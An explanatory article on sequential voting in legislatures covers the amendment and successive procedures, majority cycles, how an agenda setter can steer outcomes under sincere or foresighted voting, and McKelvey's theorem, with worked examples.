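# Amendment procedures in sequential voting: how they work and whether they can resist manipulation by whoever sets the agenda

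## What are the amendment and successive procedures?

Sequential voting chooses one option from several through a series of majority votes, each between two possibilities. Legislatures decide most bills this way, and so do many smaller bodies. *No Way Out* (Anesi and Yu, 2025) mentions academic committees, judicial panels, corporate boards and international organisations. The options, called alternatives in voting theory, are mutually exclusive, so a parliament considering a bill, an amended version of the bill and the existing law must end up with exactly one. The agenda is the order in which the alternatives come up for a vote, and the agenda setter is the person or group that chooses it.

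The theory of sequential voting focuses mainly on two procedures. In the amendment procedure, members vote on the alternatives two at a time, and the loser of each vote is eliminated. In the successive procedure, they vote on the alternatives one at a time and stop as soon as one is approved. Under either procedure, changing the agenda may change the decision, even if the members and their preferences stay the same. Barberà and Gerber trace this observation to a letter Pliny the Younger wrote in AD 105 (*Sequential voting and agenda manipulation*, 2017). The modern theory begins with Duncan Black and Robin Farquharson in the mid-twentieth century.

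### Why bodies vote in steps

With two alternatives, a simple majority vote is hard to improve on. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that always gives a definite answer, treats all voters alike, treats both alternatives alike, and responds in the right direction when a voter changes sides. With three alternatives, there may be none that more than half the members rank first. A single ballot then produces either no majority or a winner that most members may like least.

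When parliaments fill an office, they usually accept this problem and hold run-offs between the leading candidates. For bills and other motions, they usually hold a sequence of ballots, as the political scientist Bjørn Erik Rasch explains in his chapter of Döring's *Parliaments and Majority Rule in Western Europe* (1995). Each ballot offers two choices, so a simple majority can decide it. But the alternatives are no longer treated equally, because some come up before others. Horan, in *Agendas in legislative decision-making*, points out that no agenda with more than two alternatives can treat them all symmetrically.

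### The two procedures step by step

Suppose the agenda is x₁, x₂, x₃. Under the amendment procedure, the members first vote between x₁ and x₂, then between the winner and x₃. The winner of the second vote is the decision. A voting tree shows every course the voting can take, where each branching point is a vote and each end point is a final result.

```
Amendment procedure

x₁ or x₂?
├── x₁ wins:  x₁ or x₃?
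│             ├── x₁
│             └── x₃
└── x₂ wins:  x₂ or x₃?
              ├── x₂
              └── x₃
```

Under the successive procedure, members first vote on whether to approve x₁. If a majority approves it, x₁ wins and voting ends. Otherwise, x₁ is eliminated and members vote on x₂ in the same way. If they also reject x₂, x₃ wins without a separate vote.

```
Successive procedure

Approve x₁?
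├── yes:  x₁
└── no:   Approve x₂?
          ├── yes:  x₂
          └── no:   x₃
```

With m alternatives, the amendment procedure always takes m − 1 votes, because each vote removes exactly one alternative. The successive procedure takes at most m − 1 votes and sometimes only one, because voting stops once an alternative is approved. A successive voting tree has m end points, one for each alternative. An amendment tree has 2 to the power m − 1, and half of them carry the last alternative on the agenda. Under the amendment procedure, that alternative needs to win only one vote to be chosen, while either of the first two must win all m − 1.

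Predicting an outcome from a tree requires an assumption about how members vote. Sincere voters choose the option they prefer at each stage without regard to later votes, while sophisticated voters look ahead to the final result. Sincere voting is easy to define in the amendment procedure, where members choose between two named alternatives. It is less clear in the successive procedure, as Barberà and Gerber note, because a member who votes on x₁ is weighing it against everything still to come. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, 2015) adopts the common convention that a sincere member approves an alternative only if she prefers it to all those later in the agenda. This convention is strict, since a member who approved anything she found tolerable would also be sincere in an everyday sense. With enough such members, the early alternatives would do much better.

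In one of their examples, the two procedures choose different winners. Three members vote on the agenda a, b, c. One ranks the alternatives a, b, c, another b, a, c, and the third c, a, b. Under the amendment procedure, a defeats b and then c, each by two votes to one, and wins. Under the successive procedure, a loses the first vote because only one member ranks it first. Then b defeats c and wins, even though two of the three members prefer a to b.

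### Majority preference, Condorcet winners and cycles

Three assumptions rule out ties, and they hold from here on except where a result relaxes them: the number of voters is odd, every voter has strict preferences (she ranks all the alternatives and is never indifferent between two of them), and each vote is decided by simple majority. The assumption of an odd number has some basis in practice. From 1973 to 1976 the government and the opposition in Sweden each held exactly half of the 350 seats in parliament, and the chamber had to settle tied votes by drawing lots. Rasch reports that the Swedes then cut the number of seats to 349 to make ties less likely.

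Alternative x beats y if more than half of the voters prefer x to y. Under these assumptions, one of any two alternatives always beats the other. The majority relation is the complete record of which alternatives beat which. Mathematicians call this kind of relation a tournament, because it resembles the results of a competition in which every player has met every other once and no match was drawn. In theory, the majority relation is all one needs to know about the voters to work out the result of an amendment agenda under sincere voting. The successive procedure requires more information, because its result under sincere voting depends on how many voters rank an alternative above several others at once.

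An alternative that beats each of the others is called a Condorcet winner. In the example above, a is the Condorcet winner, but the successive procedure did not select it.

A Condorcet winner may not exist. Rasch gives a parliamentary example with three groups, any two of which form a majority. A minority government proposes a bill, which it ranks first, with the status quo second and an amended version of the bill last. The reforming part of the opposition ranks the amended bill first, the government's bill second and the status quo last. The conservative part ranks the status quo first, the amended bill second and the government's bill last. The government's bill then beats the status quo with the votes of the government and the reformers, the amended bill beats the government's bill with the votes of the whole opposition, and the status quo beats the amended bill with the votes of the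 government and the conservatives.

This is called a majority cycle. Each group ranks the alternatives consistently, but the majority preference runs in a circle. Whatever this parliament decides, some majority would prefer one of the other two alternatives. "What the majority wants" therefore can't be the standard for judging the result, and something other than the preferences has to settle it. In sequential voting, the agenda plays a large part in settling it.

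### The four-policy example

A slightly larger case is useful for comparing what a setter can do under different rules. It comes from Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*. A legislature has to choose one of four policies, w, x, y and z. The agenda setter likes them in alphabetical order, w best and z least, but has no vote. The three voters rank them as follows:

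- Voter 1: z, w, x, y
- Voter 2: x, y, z, w
- Voter 3: y, z, w, x

Four policies make six pairs, and each pair needs its own count.

| Pair | Voter 1 prefers | Voter 2 prefers | Voter 3 prefers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w and x | w | x | w | w beats x, 2 to 1 |
| x and y | x | x | y | x beats y, 2 to 1 |
| y and z | z | y | y | y beats z, 2 to 1 |
| z and w | z | z | z | z beats w, 3 to 0 |
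| w and y | w | y | y | y beats w, 2 to 1 |
| x and z | z | x | z | z beats x, 2 to 1 |

The first four rows form a cycle through all the policies, so there is no Condorcet winner: w beats x, x beats y, y beats z, and z beats w. Both y and z beat two other policies, while w beats only x and x beats only y.

In the row for z and w, all three voters prefer z, but w is the setter's favourite. Most disputes over agendas concern which of several majorities should get its way, and a setter who tips the balance can point to a majority that agrees with her. If the order of voting, or any other power of the setter, leads this legislature to w, she cannot point to a majority that prefers w to z, because every voter would rather have z, which was also available.

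### Which parliaments use which procedure

Rasch's chapter remains the main survey. It covers eighteen West European parliaments, mostly as they worked in the 1980s, and relies on information from specialists on each country. Fourteen used the successive procedure: Norway, Denmark, Iceland, Ireland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg, France, Germany, Austria, Spain, Portugal, Italy and Greece. Only Finland, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom used the amendment procedure, which is also the main form in the United States Congress. Scholars had still written far more about the amendment procedure. Rasch thinks this is mainly because the English-speaking world uses it.

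Many authors call the amendment procedure "Anglo-American" and the successive procedure "Euro-Latin", but the survey shows that these names fit loosely. Ireland uses the successive procedure, and three of the four European parliaments that use the amendment procedure are those of Finland, Sweden and Switzerland. History explains some of the pattern better than legal tradition does. Norway took its parliamentary habits from Denmark, which uses the successive procedure, but its practice seems to have been more mixed during its nineteenth-century union with Sweden.

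Outside Scandinavia, the classification does not rest on close inspection of actual votes. A likely source of error, according to Rasch, is that parliaments often vote on a law article by article, which an observer can mistake for the successive procedure. The count of fourteen may therefore be somewhat too high. Some political scientists treat Italian practice as a separate variant. The Swiss procedure is also hard to classify, because no single order of alternatives describes it. Parliament starts with the two proposals that differ least and works outwards, and in Horan's illustration with four proposals, the second pairing depends on which proposal won the first.

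Newer lists do little to settle these doubts. Bredereck and colleagues repeat the same eighteen assignments from a later article by Rasch. Yang (2025), in *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners*, adds the Czech Republic and Hungary to the successive group but refers readers to Rasch for the details. Agreement between such lists is therefore not independent confirmation, and a parliament that changed its rules after the 1990s could easily still be listed under its old procedure. The general pattern that the successive procedure is more common in continental Europe is safer to rely on than any single entry. Even a correct entry describes only the main form of the procedure. Real agendas often depart from it, as Ordeshook and Schwartz (1987) stressed for Congress in *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*.

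### Who fixes the order, and where the status quo stands

The presiding officer helped propose the order of voting in all eighteen parliaments, sharing the task with the government in France and Ireland and with the committee chairman in Portugal. A majority on the floor could then revise the proposal everywhere except France, Ireland, Italy and the United Kingdom, though in Denmark and Iceland only if a group of members asked for it. Rasch expects few open conflicts even where revision is possible, because a sensible presiding officer avoids proposing an order that a majority would overturn.

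Custom narrows the choice further. In twelve of the eighteen parliaments, the norm was to vote on the most extreme proposal first and move towards the moderate ones. Written rules, where they existed, were mostly vague. Norway's required a "logical order", while those of Greece and Portugal followed the order of submission. Common-law legislatures tend instead to use formal precedence, voting on an amendment before the text it would amend. The agenda setter in theoretical models, who can pick any order, is therefore a limiting case. Studying this case shows how much power comes from controlling the order, though a particular chair may be able to use only some of it.

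The status quo usually comes last in the voting order, so that members can put the bill into the best shape they can before deciding whether it should replace existing law. Under the amendment procedure, this order also means that a proposal can replace existing law only if a majority prefers it to that law, because the final vote is between the surviving proposal and the status quo. The same holds under the successive procedure if members vote sincerely, because a majority that ranks a proposal above everything later in the order also ranks it above the status quo.

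Congress votes on the status quo last, but only eight of the eighteen parliaments always do. The others often aimed to keep the last place for the government's bill, or for a committee's revised version of it. A parliament that does so can end with something that a majority likes less than the existing law. Among theorists, Barberà and Gerber place the status quo at the end of the agenda, while Ali and colleagues place it at the beginning, as a default that each new proposal has to defeat. Results from the two kinds of model can be compared only after checking where each puts the status quo.

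### Three things called manipulation

Writers on voting use "manipulation" for different acts. Rasch's parliament, with the government bill, the amended bill and the status quo, can illustrate each of them. Suppose it uses the amendment procedure and votes first between the two bills, then between the winner and the status quo. Sincere voters choose the amended bill in the first vote and the status quo in the second. Neither bill passes, although a majority prefers the government's bill to the status quo.

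Agenda manipulation means changing the result by choosing the order of votes. If everyone in this parliament votes sincerely, the alternative that comes last wins, so the chair can choose the winner. A chair who wants the amended bill, for example, can put the bill against the status quo first.

Voters vote strategically when they vote against their preference to get a better outcome. The reforming part of the opposition likes the status quo least, but sincere voting leads to the status quo. If its members instead vote for the government's bill over their own amendment in the first round, the bill survives and then defeats the status quo.

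The outcome also depends on which alternatives are put to a vote. If nobody had moved the amendment, the bill would have faced only the status quo and passed. The conservatives, who want no bill, therefore gain from an amendment they don't want enacted. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001), in *Equilibrium Agenda Formation*, study which alternatives reach the agenda when people propose them with the result in mind. Removing an option can matter as much as adding one. In a separate paper on agenda formation, Barberà and Gerber find that a chair may even be able to keep certain issues from reaching the floor.

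Terminology varies. Bredereck and colleagues, for example, call the choice of order "agenda control" and use "manipulation" only for what coalitions of voters do. The distinction matters because a rule that constrains the chair may not stop members from voting strategically or proposing an amendment to defeat a bill. Can a legislature adopt any procedure that makes even one of these tactics ineffective?

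## How much can the setter achieve when voters vote sincerely?

An agenda setter's task is easiest when everyone votes sincerely. If she knows how the members rank the alternatives, she can predict the result of every vote, because nobody will vote tactically. Suppose that she can put the alternatives in any order but cannot add or remove any. The alternatives that win under at least one order make up the attainable set. Miller (1977) showed in *Graph-Theoretical Approaches to the Theory of Voting* that, under the amendment procedure, this set is exactly the top cycle.

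### The top cycle

One alternative reaches another if a chain of majority victories leads from the first to the second. If x beats y and y beats z, then x reaches z, even if z beats x in a direct vote. The top cycle is the set of alternatives that reach all the others. In the four-policy example, the majority cycle runs through all four policies, so they all belong to the top cycle.

A Condorcet winner is the only member of the top cycle, because no other alternative beats it and so none can reach it. Without a Condorcet winner, the top cycle has at least three members. Each member beats every alternative outside the top cycle, because any alternative that beat a member could reach all the others through that member and would belong to the top cycle too.

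It follows that no outsider can win. A member of the top cycle must come up at some point in the agenda. It beats any outsider that has survived until then, and afterwards only another member can beat it. The outsiders therefore have no effect on the result, wherever the setter puts them, as Miller (2015) points out in *Complexities of Majority Voting*.

Every member of the top cycle, on the other hand, wins under some order, and the proof shows the setter how to find one. She looks for a chain of victories that begins with the alternative she wants and passes through each of the others once. Then she reverses it. Each new alternative beats the one before it, so the latest arrival always wins, and the alternative she wants arrives last. In the four-policy example, this gives an order for each policy:

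| Desired winner | Chain of victories | Order of voting | Winners of the three votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | w beats x, x beats y, y beats z | z, y, x, w | y, x, w |
| x | x beats y, y beats z, z beats w | w, z, y, x | z, y, x |
| y | y beats z, z beats w, w beats x | x, w, z, y | w, z, y |
| z | z beats w, w beats x, x beats y | y, x, w, z | x, w, z |

This setter likes w best, so she would choose the order z, y, x, w. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper that supplied the example, uses this order. All three voters prefer z to w, but z loses to y in the first vote, so the voters never compare it with w. Voters 2 and 3 eliminate z, voters 1 and 2 eliminate y, and voters 1 and 3 eliminate x, so a different pair forms the majority each time.

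With a longer list, the setter can choose an order without finding a complete chain. She counts how many victories separate each alternative from the one she wants, and puts the most distant ones first. Suppose an alternative three steps away has survived so far. At least one alternative two steps away beats it, and all of those come up next, so one of them will replace it. This repeats at each later stage until the survivor is one that her chosen alternative, which comes last, beats directly. If she wants y in the four-policy example, x is two steps away and z and w are one step away, so she starts with x, takes z and w in either order, and ends with y.

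### Why a late place helps

The policies in the four-policy example can come up in 24 orders. Policy y wins under ten of them, x and z under six each, and w under two. The last policy on the agenda wins under 18 orders and the third under the other six, so the first two never win.

Part of this pattern holds for any top cycle with more than one member. Whichever of the cycle's first two members on the agenda wins their contest, some member later on the agenda would beat it in a direct vote.

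Moving an alternative later on the agenda can never hurt it under sincere voting. To win, an alternative must beat the survivor of the votes before it and then every alternative after it. Suppose x wins, and the setter swaps it with y, the next alternative on the agenda. Now y meets the earlier survivor, and x faces the winner of that vote. Since x beats both, it still wins. A later place also leaves fewer opponents to beat, so some alternatives that would lose from an early place can win from a late one.

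Coming last still does not guarantee a win. Policy w comes last in six orders and loses in four of them because it beats only x, so the setter needs x to survive until the final vote. That happens only in the orders y, z, x, w and z, y, x, w. A rule that fixed even one place in the order could therefore prevent her from getting w. For example, if z were the status quo and had to come last, only y or z could win.

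When voters vote sincerely, a Condorcet winner wins under every order, because it beats the survivor of the earlier votes whenever it enters and then beats everything that follows. A setter who can only rearrange the list therefore has no power when a Condorcet winner exists. Her power under the amendment procedure depends on how often no Condorcet winner exists.

Miller gives figures for how often there is no Condorcet winner when every ranking is equally likely. With three voters and three alternatives, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings have none, or about 6 per cent. With a very large number of voters, the share is about 9 per cent for three alternatives, 50 per cent for eleven and 85 per cent for fifty. He regards random rankings as a worst case because they make almost every contest between two alternatives a near tie. Cycles become much rarer if voters even slightly tend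 to place the alternatives on a common scale, such as left to right.

### The successive procedure does not protect a Condorcet winner

The successive procedure can pass over a Condorcet winner, as the earlier example with three members showed, so the setter may have a choice of results even when there is one. Assume again that a sincere member approves an alternative only if she ranks it above everything still to come. Yang gives an example with three voters:

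- Voter 1: a, b, c, d
- Voter 2: d, a, b, c
- Voter 3: b, c, a, d

Voters 1 and 2 prefer a to b and to c, while voters 1 and 3 prefer a to d, so a is the Condorcet winner. Suppose the agenda is a, b, c, d. Only voter 1 ranks a above all three others, so a loses the first vote. Voters 1 and 3 then rank b above c and d, so b wins. Although a majority prefers a to each rival, a loses because the successive procedure requires the same majority to prefer it to all of them.

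The order b, a, c, d leads to an even worse outcome. Only voter 3 ranks b first, so b fails. Only voter 1 ranks a above both c and d, so a fails too. Voters 1 and 3 then approve c, although all three voters prefer b to c and two of them prefer a to c. Of the 24 possible orders, a wins under 14, b under eight and c under two, whereas under the amendment procedure a would win under all 24.

According to Bredereck and colleagues, a Condorcet winner is certain to win under the successive procedure only if it is in one of the last two places on the agenda. No earlier alternative can then be accepted, because a majority prefers the Condorcet winner to it and so does not rank it above everything that remains. That leaves the Condorcet winner with at most one opponent, which it beats.

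They also give a method for finding out whether a setter can make a particular alternative win. She puts it last and works backwards, each time adding to the front an unused alternative that no majority ranks above everything already placed. If she can place them all, her choice wins under that agenda; otherwise, it can't win under any agenda. In Yang's example, a setter who wants c can add d, then a, then b, which gives the order b, a, d, c. A setter who wants d gets stuck at once, because a majority prefers each of a, b and c to d.

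The reversed chain from the amendment procedure also works under the successive procedure. Each alternative but the last loses to the next one in the order, so no majority can rank it above all those that remain. Voters therefore reject each alternative in turn until only the last remains. The setter can thus obtain any member of the top cycle under either procedure, a finding that Yang traces to Black and Miller. The successive procedure sometimes also lets her obtain alternatives outside the top cycle, as the victories of b and c show.

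Late places help under this definition of sincerity, because an alternative then has fewer rivals to outrank at once. Miller also considers members who approve any bill they prefer to the status quo. If d is the status quo in Yang's example and comes last, a majority prefers each of the other three alternatives to it, so whichever comes first wins. An early place is then best, but the setter can still make a, b or c win by putting it first.

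### Policies that vary in several dimensions

Many political choices are matters of degree. A committee that sets a budget can always consider a slightly larger or smaller amount, so there is no natural list of alternatives. Duncan Black proved that a Condorcet winner still exists if the committee has to settle only one amount, has an odd number of members, and each member prefers amounts closer to her ideal. The winner is the median member's ideal amount, which beats every other amount in a majority vote.

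A second dimension usually removes it. Suppose a committee of three is deciding how much to change two budgets, in millions. Member A wants no change to either (0, 0). Member B wants to add 10 to the first budget only (10, 0), and member C wants to add 10 to the second only (0, 10). Each member prefers policies closer to her ideal, measured by straight-line distance. The current proposal is (3, 3), which adds 3 to each budget.

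Any two members can outvote the third, so the setter needs a proposal that two members prefer to the current one. Reflecting the current proposal across the line through two members' ideal policies gives a point exactly as far from both members as the current proposal is. A point just short of that reflection, on the way from the current proposal, is a little closer to both, so they vote for it. The setter can repeat this with a different pair each time. The table gives the squared distance of each proposal from each member's ideal, and smaller numbers are better for that member.

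| Proposal | A | B | C | Who prefers it to the one above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 18 | 58 | 58 | starting point |
| (6, 6) | 72 | 52 | 52 | B and C |
| (6, −5) | 61 | 41 | 261 | A and B |
| (14, 3) | 205 | 25 | 245 | B and C |
| (−13, 3) | 178 | 538 | 218 | A and C |

After four votes, the committee has cut the first budget by 13, which no member wanted, and all three members are worse off than they were at (3, 3).

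McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that this can happen almost anywhere. His theorem covers policies in two or more dimensions and at least three voters who, as in the example, prefer policies closer to their ideal. Either there is a policy that no other beats, or a finite chain of majority victories connects any policy to any other. In the second case, the top cycle is the whole space, and a setter who chooses both the proposals and their order can lead sincere voters from any starting point to any policy she likes.

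In the proof, the setter first moves the committee far from the centre and then brings it back. Call a line a median line if no more than half of the ideal policies lie on either side of it. If all median lines cross at one point, no policy beats that point. Otherwise, from any policy, the setter can find a median line such that reflecting the policy across it gives a point further from the centre. By repeating this step, she can go as far out as she likes. From a distant policy, she then needs at most two votes to take the committee to any policy nearer the centre.

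An unbeaten policy in two or more dimensions requires an exact balance of preferences. With an odd number of voters who all have different ideal policies, one voter's ideal must lie at the centre, and the others must form pairs on exactly opposite sides of it, though not necessarily at equal distances. Leventhall points out in *Order, order!* that a slight change in one voter's ideal can destroy this balance.

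McKelvey later showed, in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), that the theorem does not depend on straight-line distance. It requires only that preferences vary continuously and that no two people's preferences coincide locally. Majority votes can then generally lead to almost any policy, including one that every voter likes less than some available alternative.

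Schofield (1983), in *Generic Instability of Majority Rule*, extended the analysis to smooth preferences in general and worked out how many dimensions are needed to rule out an unbeaten policy. For almost all combinations of preferences, two dimensions are enough with an odd number of voters, and three are needed with an even number. One further dimension makes cycles dense, so every region of the policy space, however small, contains policies that belong to a cycle.

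### How much the theorems establish

These results alarmed political theorists. Fiorina and Shepsle, in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, thought the results had caused "much mischief". McKelvey proved that a chain of majority votes exists, but not that a committee has ever followed one or that a setter could get a committee to do so. Whether people can be led in this way is an empirical question, and Charles Plott and Michael Levine ran a well-known experiment on it.

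The theorem also leaves open how long the chain will be. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) addresses this question using the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line. Its radius r measures how far the voters are from the exact balance that would produce an unbeaten policy. The paper shows that one vote can move the result at most 2r further from the centre of the yolk, so k votes can move it at most 2kr further.

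In the budget example, the yolk is the largest circle that fits inside the triangle formed by the three ideal policies. Its radius is about 2.9, so each vote can move the policy outwards by up to 5.9. The last proposal in the table is about 16 from the centre. If the radius were 0.1, the setter would need at least 80 votes to get that far out. A committee of three members with sharply different aims is therefore unusually easy for the setter to move. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be smaller, relative to the spread of opinion, when there are more voters.

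Long outward chains also swing widely from side to side. In the budget example, the committee goes from adding 14 to the first budget to cutting it by 13 in a single vote. A custom against large changes would block such a move. Feld and colleagues calculate the effect for a yolk of radius 1 and a rule that proposals must lie within 6 of the current policy. At a distance of 2 from the centre, the setter can still move outwards by the full 2 in one vote. At a distance of 10 she can move only about 0.6, and at 30 only 0.2.

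Besides this freedom to propose whatever she likes, the setter needs to know every member's preferences. Members must vote for a proposal even if they like it only slightly better than the current one. The setter must also be free to start from the status quo instead of leaving it until last. McKelvey recognised most of these conditions.

The assumption of sincere voting may be hardest to defend when the setter has to announce the whole order in advance. In the budget example, B and C give up (3, 3) for (6, 6) because they like (6, 6) slightly better, and three votes later both have a policy they like far less. If they had seen the remaining proposals and known how the others would vote, they would have had good reason to keep (3, 3).

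## How do voters who look ahead vote, and what does that change?

In AD 105 the Roman Senate had to decide what to do with the freedmen, or former slaves, of the consul Afranius Dexter. Dexter had died violently, and nobody knew whether he had killed himself, ordered his freedmen to kill him, or been murdered by them. Pliny the Younger proposed letting the freedmen go. Some senators wanted to banish them to an island, and others wanted to put them to death.

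The supporters of banishment and death sat together so that they could defeat acquittal first and then settle the sentence between themselves. Pliny insisted that the Senate count the three camps separately. He later defended this in a letter to the jurist Titius Aristo, arguing that people who were about to disagree with each other should not first combine against a third group. He also stood to gain from a separate count, because his camp was the largest of the three. It was presumably short of a majority, since a majority would have won under either method. Whitton, in *The art of persuasion in Pliny, Epistles 8.14*, calls the argument "a barrage of legal sophistry". McLean (2019), in *Precursors to Public Choice*, counts Pliny among the first theorists of social choice.

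The letter became a running example for Farquharson (1969), in *Theory of voting*. Pliny does not record anyone's second choice, but he remarks that banishment is closer to acquittal than to death. Suppose, then, that the camps rank the verdicts as follows:

- Acquittal camp: acquittal, banishment, death
- Banishment camp: banishment, acquittal, death
- Death camp: death, banishment, acquittal

If no camp has a majority, any two can outvote the third. Banishment is then the Condorcet winner, because the senators who favor death prefer it to acquittal and those who favor acquittal prefer it to death. Under the successive procedure, the result depends on which verdict is voted on first and on whether the senators look ahead.

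| First vote | If it fails, the Senate chooses between | Result if all vote sincerely | Result if all look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquit? | banishment and death | banishment | banishment |
| Put to death? | acquittal and banishment | banishment | banishment |
| Banish? | acquittal and death | acquittal | banishment |

When banishment is voted on first, sincere voters who favor death vote against it because they want a harsher sentence. That leaves acquittal and death, and the other two camps choose acquittal. If the voters who favor death look ahead, they vote for banishment to avoid acquittal. They have the same reason to abandon their own proposal when all three camps are counted in a single vote.

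Something like this happened in the Senate. The senator who had proposed death withdrew his motion and joined the supporters of banishment. Pliny thought he did so because he feared that acquittal would win a three-way count. His followers then had to choose between banishment and acquittal. Pliny never says which won. Whitton thinks acquittal did, but under the rankings above, banishment would have won if all the senator's followers had joined him.

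### Working back from the last vote

Farquharson called voting with this kind of foresight "sophisticated voting". He defined it using strategies, which are complete plans for how to vote at every point the voting might reach. One strategy dominates another if it never gives the voter a worse result, whatever the others do, and sometimes gives her a better one. Sophisticated voters discard their dominated strategies. Since they expect each other to do this, more strategies may become dominated, and they discard those too, until no dominated strategies remain.

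This is a lot of work even in small cases. An amendment tree with four alternatives contains seven possible votes, so each voter has 2⁷ = 128 strategies, and three voters have more than two million combinations of strategies. McKelvey and Niemi (1978) gave a much simpler method in *A multistage game representation of sophisticated voting for binary procedures*, which treats each vote as a separate small game.

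The method, which game theorists call backward induction, starts at the end of the tree. In a final vote, only two alternatives remain, so voting for the one she prefers can never hurt a voter, and it helps her if the others are evenly split. The alternative that the majority prefers therefore wins, and we can replace the vote with that winner. Each vote just before the end then becomes a choice between two known results, and the same reasoning applies. Repeating this step back to the first vote gives the final result.

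The theory predicts nothing unless voters discard dominated strategies. If all three voters plan to vote for the same option, none can change the result alone, so none gains by switching, even if all three dislike the option. Osborne (2025), in the textbook *Models in Political Economy*, points out that any alternative could win this way.

Once the voters have discarded these strategies, all the strategies that remain lead to the same result. At each vote, each of the two branches leads to a known result. If the results differ, every voter strictly prefers one of them, and an odd number of voters can't tie. If they are the same, the vote makes no difference. Barberà and Gerber use this argument to show that sequential votes of this kind are dominance solvable, which is the term for this property.

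When voters look ahead, the result depends only on the tree and the majority relation. Osborne shows that the voters together act like a single person who prefers x to y whenever a majority does. Her preferences may form a cycle, but she can always choose because she never faces more than two results at once.

This changes the successive procedure a lot, because its result under sincere voting depends on more than the majority relation. In the earlier example with the agenda a, b, c, sincere voters passed over a, the Condorcet winner, and chose b. With foresight, the member who ranks c first and a second sees that c would lose to b in the final vote, so she approves a, and a wins. A Condorcet winner always wins when everyone looks ahead, because it wins any final vote in which it appears, and a majority therefore votes for the option that leads to it in each earlier vote.

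### The setter's order in the four-policy example

In the four-policy example, the setter gets her favourite, w, from sincere voters by choosing the order z, y, x, w. The tree below shows what happens if the voters look ahead. The letter after each arrow is the policy that finally wins if voting reaches that point.

```
z or y?  → y
├── z wins:  z or x?  → z
│            ├── z wins:  z or w?  → z
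│            └── x wins:  x or w?  → w
└── y wins:  y or x?  → y
             ├── y wins:  y or w?  → y
             └── x wins:  x or w?  → w
```

Both z and y would beat w in a final vote, but x would lose to it. A vote for x at the second stage is therefore in effect a vote for w. The next table shows the votes that actually take place.

| Vote | Final results at stake | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Winner |
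|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z or y | z or y | z | y | y | y |
| y or x | y or w | x | y | y | y |
| y or w | y or w | w | y | y | y |

Only one vote differs from sincere voting. Voter 2 likes x best, but at the second stage she votes for y because x would then lose to w, which she likes least. The setter, who has no vote and likes the policies in alphabetical order, gets y, her third choice.

Majority preferences still form a cycle when voters look ahead, and a majority still prefers x to y. But in this order, x has to face w after beating y, and it would lose that vote.

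### Formulas for the result

The same reasoning gives a formula for each procedure. Write A for the result under the amendment procedure and S for the result under the successive procedure, when everyone looks ahead. With only one alternative, both results are that alternative. With more, Barberà and Gerber define them step by step:

- A(x₁, x₂, x₃, …, xₘ) is the majority's choice between A(x₁, x₃, …, xₘ) and A(x₂, x₃, …, xₘ).
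- S(x₁, x₂, …, xₘ) is the majority's choice between x₁ and S(x₂, …, xₘ).

The first formula compares what follows if x₁ survives the opening vote with what follows if x₂ does. The second compares x₁ with the result of rejecting it.

The successive formula compares the last two alternatives, then the winner with the alternative before them, and so on to the front of the agenda. Miller notes that sincere voters would decide in exactly this way under the amendment procedure if the order were reversed. With the order z, y, x, w, the first comparison is between w and x, and w wins. Then y beats w and z, so the successive procedure also gives y.

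The amendment formula takes more work, because an amendment tree with ten alternatives contains 511 possible votes. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast found a shortcut. They were studying how the rules for building an agenda limit what majorities can do, the subject of *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (1981). Their method needs only a list:

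1. Put the last alternative on the list.
2. Go through the agenda from back to front, adding an alternative only if it beats everything already on the list.
3. The alternative added last is the result.

For z, y, x, w, the list starts with w. Policy x loses to w, so it stays off. Policy y beats w and joins the list. Policy z beats w but loses to y, so it stays off, and y is the result. With ten alternatives, this method takes at most 45 comparisons.

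To see why the list method works, suppose the list for x₃ to xₘ is complete and t was the last to join it. Whichever of x₁ and x₂ survives the opening vote wins if it beats everything on the list, and otherwise t wins. If neither beats the whole list, t wins whatever happens in the opening vote. If only one does, it also beats t, which is on the list, so a majority votes for it. If both do, the one that a majority prefers wins. In each case the winner is the alternative that the list method would add last.

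Under both formulas, a late place on the agenda becomes a disadvantage. The last alternative can win only if it is a Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats every other alternative. Moving a winning alternative towards the front never hurts it. Under the amendment procedure, for example, any alternative that the winner moves ahead of either stays off the list or loses to the winner. The winner therefore still joins the list, and none of the alternatives that remain ahead of it on the agenda can join after it.

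Under the amendment procedure, foresight either leaves the sincere result unchanged or replaces it with one that a majority prefers. The sincere winner has beaten everything after it in the agenda, so it always joins the list. If another alternative wins with foresight, it must have joined the list later, so it comes earlier in the agenda and beats the sincere winner. In the four-policy example, foresight replaces w with y, which voters 2 and 3 prefer.

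The successive procedure offers no such assurance. Suppose three voters decide on the agenda a, b, c, d:

- Voter 1: a, d, b, c
- Voter 2: b, c, a, d
- Voter 3: c, a, b, d

If the voters vote sincerely, a and b fail with one vote each, and c then beats d. If they look ahead, they know that c would win the final vote, so voters 1 and 2 would approve b in the second vote. To prevent that, voters 1 and 3 approve a in the first vote. So a wins, although voters 2 and 3 both prefer c. Voter 3 would have got her favourite, c, if nobody had looked ahead, but she can't get it by voting sincerely on her own, because voters 1 and 2 would then elect b.

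### The dispute over sincere voting

Backward induction needs only a tree with one alternative at each end point. Sincere voting can be harder to define because a branch may lead to several alternatives, as in the successive procedure. Miller and the political scientist Thomas Schwartz disagreed about this in a series of articles from 2008 to 2010, beginning with Schwartz's *Parliamentary procedure* (2008).

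Farquharson's trees show, at each point, the set of alternatives that can still win. In his definition, a sincere voter ignores the alternatives available on both sides of the vote and chooses the side with her favourite among the rest. Schwartz used a kind of tree he had developed with Peter Ordeshook, in which each point has a single alternative attached. A sincere voter compares the alternatives attached to the two branches. The two definitions agree under the amendment procedure because each vote is between two named alternatives.

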